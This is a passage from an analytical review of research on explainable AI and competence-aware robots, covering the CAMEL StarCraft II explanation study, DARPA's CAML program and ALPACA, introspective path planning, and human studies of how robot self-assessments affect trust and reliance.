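Participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II. They played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying CAMEL's explanations of recorded games. Druce and colleagues report that mental models and scores improved after the explanations, and that they found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Participants got better at choosing when to use the AI. Some also learned to work around its faults, such as by luring enemies out of the bottom left quadrant before the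 AI could fail.

Pilot tests had shown that people's first impressions were hard to correct. Some players saw a few failures, said the "AI is terrible" and were reluctant to use it again, even though it worked in most waves. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the AI as if it were a person, saying it was "scared of the big enemies". One player thought it planned to attack the biggest enemy, when it may only have been attacking the nearest one.

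These ideas often persisted after the researchers warned people what to expect. The team responded with a guided tutorial in which participants read explanations aloud, reflected on what they meant, and compared clear examples of good and bad play before exploring on their own. In Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, Druce says the explanations are meant for repeated use in training, not as a "one-off" exposure.

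Druce and colleagues say the full findings are "presented elsewhere", but no such publication appears to be available. Their paper does not report the number of participants or the size of the effects, and it does not mention a group that went without explanations. *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) later presented a playable version of the system, not study results. The firm says the evaluation "supported all major hypotheses", but it gives no figures either.

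### What could explain the improvement

Practice could explain the improvement, since everyone apparently went through the stages in the same order and had spent more time with the game and the AI by the last one. The lack of significant improvement before the explanations is only weak evidence against this. People had no experience with the AI until the second stage, and they may have needed a while to notice a failure that depends on an odd number of marines. A significant gain in one stage and a nonsignificant gain in another also do not show that the two gains differ.

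The tutorial could have helped even without a causal model, because researchers guided people through recorded games and pointed out good and bad play. To test this, a control group could spend the same time on the same recordings without the counterfactuals. Gunning and Aha listed a no-explanation condition in DARPA's evaluation plan. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a similar trial, which randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations of an agent's failures and 33 to receive none.

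The planted failures were also unusually easy to explain. The researchers wrote them as short rules about position, health and the number of units, and CAMEL's causal model used the same kinds of features, so an explanation could match the real cause almost word for word. The Amidar agent's failures did not come from such rules, and the team could not get sensible explanations of them. The StarCraft result is decent evidence that people can use a correct, simple account of when a machine fails, but much weaker evidence that CAMEL could find such an account for an agent whose faults nobody had designed.

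An independent experiment supports part of the case for causal explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) reports a StarCraft II study with 120 participants, in which explanations from a causal model helped people predict an agent's actions better than a baseline did, but had no significant effect on trust. This result is more encouraging for calibration than that of the Amidar study, because people can use better predictions to decide when to rely on the agent. *CausalXRL* (2026) evaluated causal explanations in another strategy game through a smaller, qualitative study with eight expert players.

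### The case against explaining after the fact

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reject the approach more broadly. They criticize explanations that, like CAMEL's, come from a second, simpler model built to describe an opaque one. They argue that if the second model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be opaque. If it doesn't match completely, its explanations are unfaithful, or nobody knows whether they are faithful. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs against real outcomes, so that people could rely on it because it performs consistently, whether or not they understand how it works. They accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

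The argument against explanations that nobody has checked is strong, and CAMEL's 99% accuracy figure is not enough to check them. But a partial explanation can still be correct about what the user has to decide. A player doesn't need a complete account of the network. They need to know, for example, that the AI fails when an enemy is in the bottom left quadrant and the number of marines is odd. Researchers can test that claim by repeatedly setting up the situation with odd and even numbers of marines.

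Verifying outputs also works best when someone can check an answer before acting on it, but a commander who gives an AI half of the defense learns whether that was a good idea only after the fight. Past performance helps with that decision if the tests covered similar conditions, though an overall success rate would not show which third of the waves the AI fails in. The "What If" panel in the Amidar interface already came close to what Afroogh and colleagues want, since it ran the agent under changed conditions and reported how well it did without explaining why. ALPACA, the firm's next DARPA project on trust, developed this approach for robots that predict their own chances of success.

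## Robots that estimate and report their own competence

ALPACA (Advancing Learning via Probabilistic Causal Analysis for Competency Awareness) was Charles River Analytics' project in DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) program. *Competence* here means the probability that a machine will complete a given task under given conditions. DARPA wanted learning systems that could identify their own strategies, the conditions those strategies suit and their chance of success, and report all this in words an operator can use.

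DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), which announced the program, gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times. If the figures stood for roughly 900 successes in 1,000 and 99 in 100, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 88% to 92% and from about 95% to nearly 100%, so the second car would still be the better choice despite its shorter record. A bigger concern is whether its 99% accuracy was measured on streets like the rider's.

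A robot's competence report has to cover the conditions it operates in as well as its success rates. The solicitation reproduced in DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* asked for systems that record the conditions they have encountered, summarize their behavior as strategies, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly", and combine the two into "competency statements". Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported a plan for three years of research and a year of demonstrations on military platforms. The first four contracts, worth $20.9 million, went to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. Charles River worked under a separate contract. DARPA now lists the program as complete.

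DARPA planned to evaluate the accuracy of the machine's report, "not the human-perception of the machine's competency", according to the solicitation text in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*. It also wanted the final demonstrations to test whether the systems were useful in military operations, but a team could score well for accuracy without showing a report to any operator.

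BAE's *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a system that estimates how well a network judges distances to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The system identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected the network's competence. Its performance estimates scored 99% for fidelity when it could use the full detail of those conditions, but 80% when it had to give a high-level summary covering only a few combinations of them, which is probably what a busy operator would need.

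### From a slippery grid to a campus robot

Charles River ran ALPACA with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin. According to Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths*, the team began by training an agent in MiniGrid, a simple grid world for testing learning agents. The agent learned to take the shortest path on normal surfaces and to keep well away from obstacles on slippery ones.

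The team then tried to recover these strategies from the agent's paths alone, and over many trials they found clusters that matched different strategies. The method could therefore work on a system whose inner workings are unavailable. But the firm gives no figure for how often a path landed in the right cluster, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had created the strategies. With an unfamiliar agent, the clusters might reflect different obstacle layouts rather than different strategies.

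Other researchers have clustered richer data. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) grouped an agent's behavior by measures of what they call "interestingness", then estimated which task elements were most responsible for it.

ALPACA's next step was to learn a causal model, as CAMEL had done, this one linking conditions to performance. In the earlier delivery example, the robot succeeds on 95% of dry trips and 50% of wet ones. Suppose 80% of its night trips are on wet ground but only 20% of its day trips are. It would then succeed on 59% of night trips and 86% of day trips. An operator who reads "59% at night" might wait until morning, which wouldn't help if the ground stayed wet. A causal model should identify the wet ground as the problem.

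The firm's accounts of the project mix finished work with plans:

| Step | Status in the firm's accounts |
|---|---|
| Train an agent on normal and slippery surfaces in MiniGrid | Done |
| Recover its strategies by clustering its paths | Done, without accuracy figures |
| Produce competence statements from a causal model | Described as a capability, without results |
| Train an agent in AirSim, a realistic simulator for drones and cars | Described as the next step |
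| Move the agent to the Campus Jackal, a wheeled outdoor robot | Planned |

A picture caption on Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* page says that the Campus Jackal "uses ALPACA" to navigate a university campus, but the page gives no trial results. It also describes an operator interface that shows measures of performance and recommends when to make adjustments.

### A map with a chance of success on every path

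The university partners published the most detailed results. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges funding from the ALPACA contract and the National Science Foundation. None of its five authors worked at Charles River.

Their robot plans on a map of places joined by edges, such as the corridors between rooms. Each edge has an expected travel time and a probability that the robot will get through. The planner searches for the route with the lowest expected total time, including time spent recovering from failures. If a corridor takes 60 seconds, a safe detour takes 90, and a failure in the corridor adds 300, the corridor's expected time is 60 + 300*p* seconds, where *p* is the probability of failure. The robot should therefore take the detour once *p* exceeds 0.1.

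The hard part is estimating *p* before the robot has crashed. Failures are too rare to train a network directly on images of them, so Rabiee and colleagues split the problem in two. The first network learns where the robot's vision is likely to go wrong. The robot estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras, which works badly on blank walls and reflective surfaces. During training, a depth camera supplies the correct distances, so the robot can label its mistakes without a person's help.

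The second part predicts whether those mistakes will cause a navigation failure. One network processes all the suspect patches together, in their original positions, with the rest of the image blanked out. Another processes each patch separately. The system predicts a failure only if both networks' outputs support it, and it distinguishes failures that end the task, such as collisions, from those a person can fix.

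The robot combines these predictions over time with the update

*l*ₜ = logit *p*(failure | imageₜ) + *l*ₜ₋₁ − *l*₀

Here *l* is the log-odds of failure on an edge, and logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The starting value *l*₀ comes from the prior probability of failure. Each image-based prediction already includes that prior, so the formula subtracts it to avoid counting it again. With a prior of 0.01, two successive readings of 0.3 have a large effect:

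| Stage | Log-odds | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | −4.60 | 0.01 |
| After the first reading of 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| After the second reading of 0.3 | 2.90 | 0.95 |

A 30% chance of failure is 30 times the prior of 1%. Each reading multiplies the odds of failure by about 42.

The formula assumes that the readings are independent given whether the edge causes a failure. That is doubtful if the robot passes the same shiny wall twice in the same light, because whatever caused the network's error the first time will probably cause it again. If the second image adds no new information, the probability should stay at 0.30. This error wouldn't change the robot's route in the corridor example, since 0.30 already justifies the detour, but it would matter much more to an operator who saw "95% chance of failure" on a screen.

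Rabiee and colleagues tested the system on a simulated car in AirSim and indoors on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot. The Husky tests used a 60-square-meter maze and a building floor of more than 400 square meters, where the robot drove over 1.5 km. In each setting, the robot trained in one place and then made random trips in another.

They compared it with a planner that ignores competence and with a "frequentist" planner, which counts past failures on each edge and avoids edges where the robot has often failed. The failure counts below follow from the paper's figures for avoided failures:

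| Test | Trips | Completed with the new planner | Completed with the frequentist planner | Failures, new vs. frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100 | 97 | 83 | 3 vs. 17 |
| Maze | 11 | 11 | 8 | 0 vs. 4 |
| Building floor | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0 vs. 4 |

The paper's main result is a reduction of more than 80% in navigation failures compared with the frequentist planner. That planner has to fail in a place before it learns to avoid it, so the gap would probably narrow if both robots worked in one building for months. The advantage is real for a robot that has just arrived somewhere new, a common military situation.

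The robot avoided failures without taking very long detours. On trips that both planners completed, its average time was within 4% of the average for an ideal planner that knew every failure probability in advance.

The method was less impressive at predicting failures than at choosing routes, correctly predicting more than 70% of each type of failure in the simulated test environment. Most of its errors involved hazards that looked very different from those in training. A network that predicted failures directly from whole images did about as well in familiar surroundings but much worse in new ones, which supports the decision to model vision errors first. The method covers only failures that begin with vision, so it would not necessarily detect the slippery ground from the MiniGrid experiment, since a robot can slip on a wet floor even when it sees the floor correctly.

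These tests show that the robot plans better, but they don't show that operators can better judge when to trust it. The planner needs estimates good enough to choose between routes, while an operator who completes 80% of trips by remote control needs to know whether a robot that reports an 85% chance of success actually succeeds 85% of the time. Rabiee and colleagues report how often the robot predicted the right type of outcome, but not whether its probabilities matched the actual failure rates.

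### Whether self-reports improve people's reliance

Charles River does not appear to have published a test of ALPACA with people. The closest substitute is *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a study from the University of Colorado Boulder and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In it, 155 people recruited online guided a simulated robot across a grid. Craters ended the mission, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could take over or hand back control at any time.

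Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one group, the software based this rating on 100 simulated runs of the task, and for another it picked the rating at random. All participants also did tasks without a report.

Accurate reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports (p < .0001), but participants also abandoned more missions when they saw reports. They lost 3 bonus points for abandoning a mission and 5 for failing one, so some of the avoided failures may have been missions that people gave up on. The test also treated 904 tasks as independent even though each person did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

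The clearest finding was that people drove more themselves when the robot's report was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when the report was better. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate. This is good evidence that a self-report can change what people do, but it also means a wrong report can lead them to the wrong choice.

Trust ratings did not rise significantly with accurate reports (p = .06 for the robot's capability and .25 for its reliability). Accurate reports should lower trust on hard tasks, so this is not necessarily a bad result. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), which also describes an online navigation study, does report increased trust and better performance.

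A newer experiment, reported in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), measured both kinds of mistaken reliance. Sixteen staff of HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, labeled photographs with two AI classifiers, each 80% accurate. One classifier based its confidence on the probability its network assigned to the chosen label, which can be high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was right. Each asked for help when it was likely to need it.

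In the first round, eight people labeled 50 images with each classifier:

| Average per session | Simple confidence | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Reported trust also rose by about 34%. The first two rows are much stronger evidence of calibration than the trust rating, since people relied on the machine less when it was wrong and more when it was right. A second round with eight other people gave similar results. However, participants could see for themselves whether each photograph showed a ship or a truck, and an operator usually can't check a distant robot's prospects this way. All the participants also had experience with AI and worked for the company that built the system.

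A robot's forecast of its own performance, made before departure, can go out of date when conditions change. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, had a simulated robot compare its observations with its model's predictions. The robot recalculated its confidence if the model gave a total probability below 5% to all outcomes less likely than the one observed. It completed more deliveries in changing surroundings than a robot that assessed itself only at the start. DARPA funded this work under the contract number right after ALPACA's, so it probably belonged to the same program.

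The team later tried the method on a real Jackal robot. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), a cardboard box blocked the robot's path in ten runs. The robot's report fell to "very bad confidence", the operator drove it around the box, and the report recovered to "very good". The only operator was Conlon, who had helped design the system. The robot's camera detected the box by its tags, so the robot would have needed another way to detect an unmarked hazard.

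People may also ignore information that should make them cautious. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants considered a home healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. They were more likely to side with the robot than with the person, and most often assumed that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. They overtrusted the robot whether it communicated with high or low transparency.

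The best wording for a competence report is still an open question. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) tested reports that combined a robot's estimated success rate, a likely way it would fail, and its record on a similar task. In one example, the robot had succeeded at the similar task in 7 of 10 attempts. This record is a useful warning against complete confidence, but ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and a report of "70%" alone omits that range.

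*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that AI agents' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated and may mislead users. It proposes studying whether people do better with reliability figures from repeated tests than with the agent's stated confidence. Such figures would suit a robot doing familiar work, but an operator sending it somewhere new would still need a prediction of how well it will perform there.

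Repeated use could also undo the benefit of a good first report. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot's hardware can wear out while its user grows more confident through uneventful use. It describes overtrust after many routine handovers as the most important case, and says single-session studies cannot detect it. The Colorado team's online participants completed only a short series of tasks, and HRL's participants worked with each classifier for one session.
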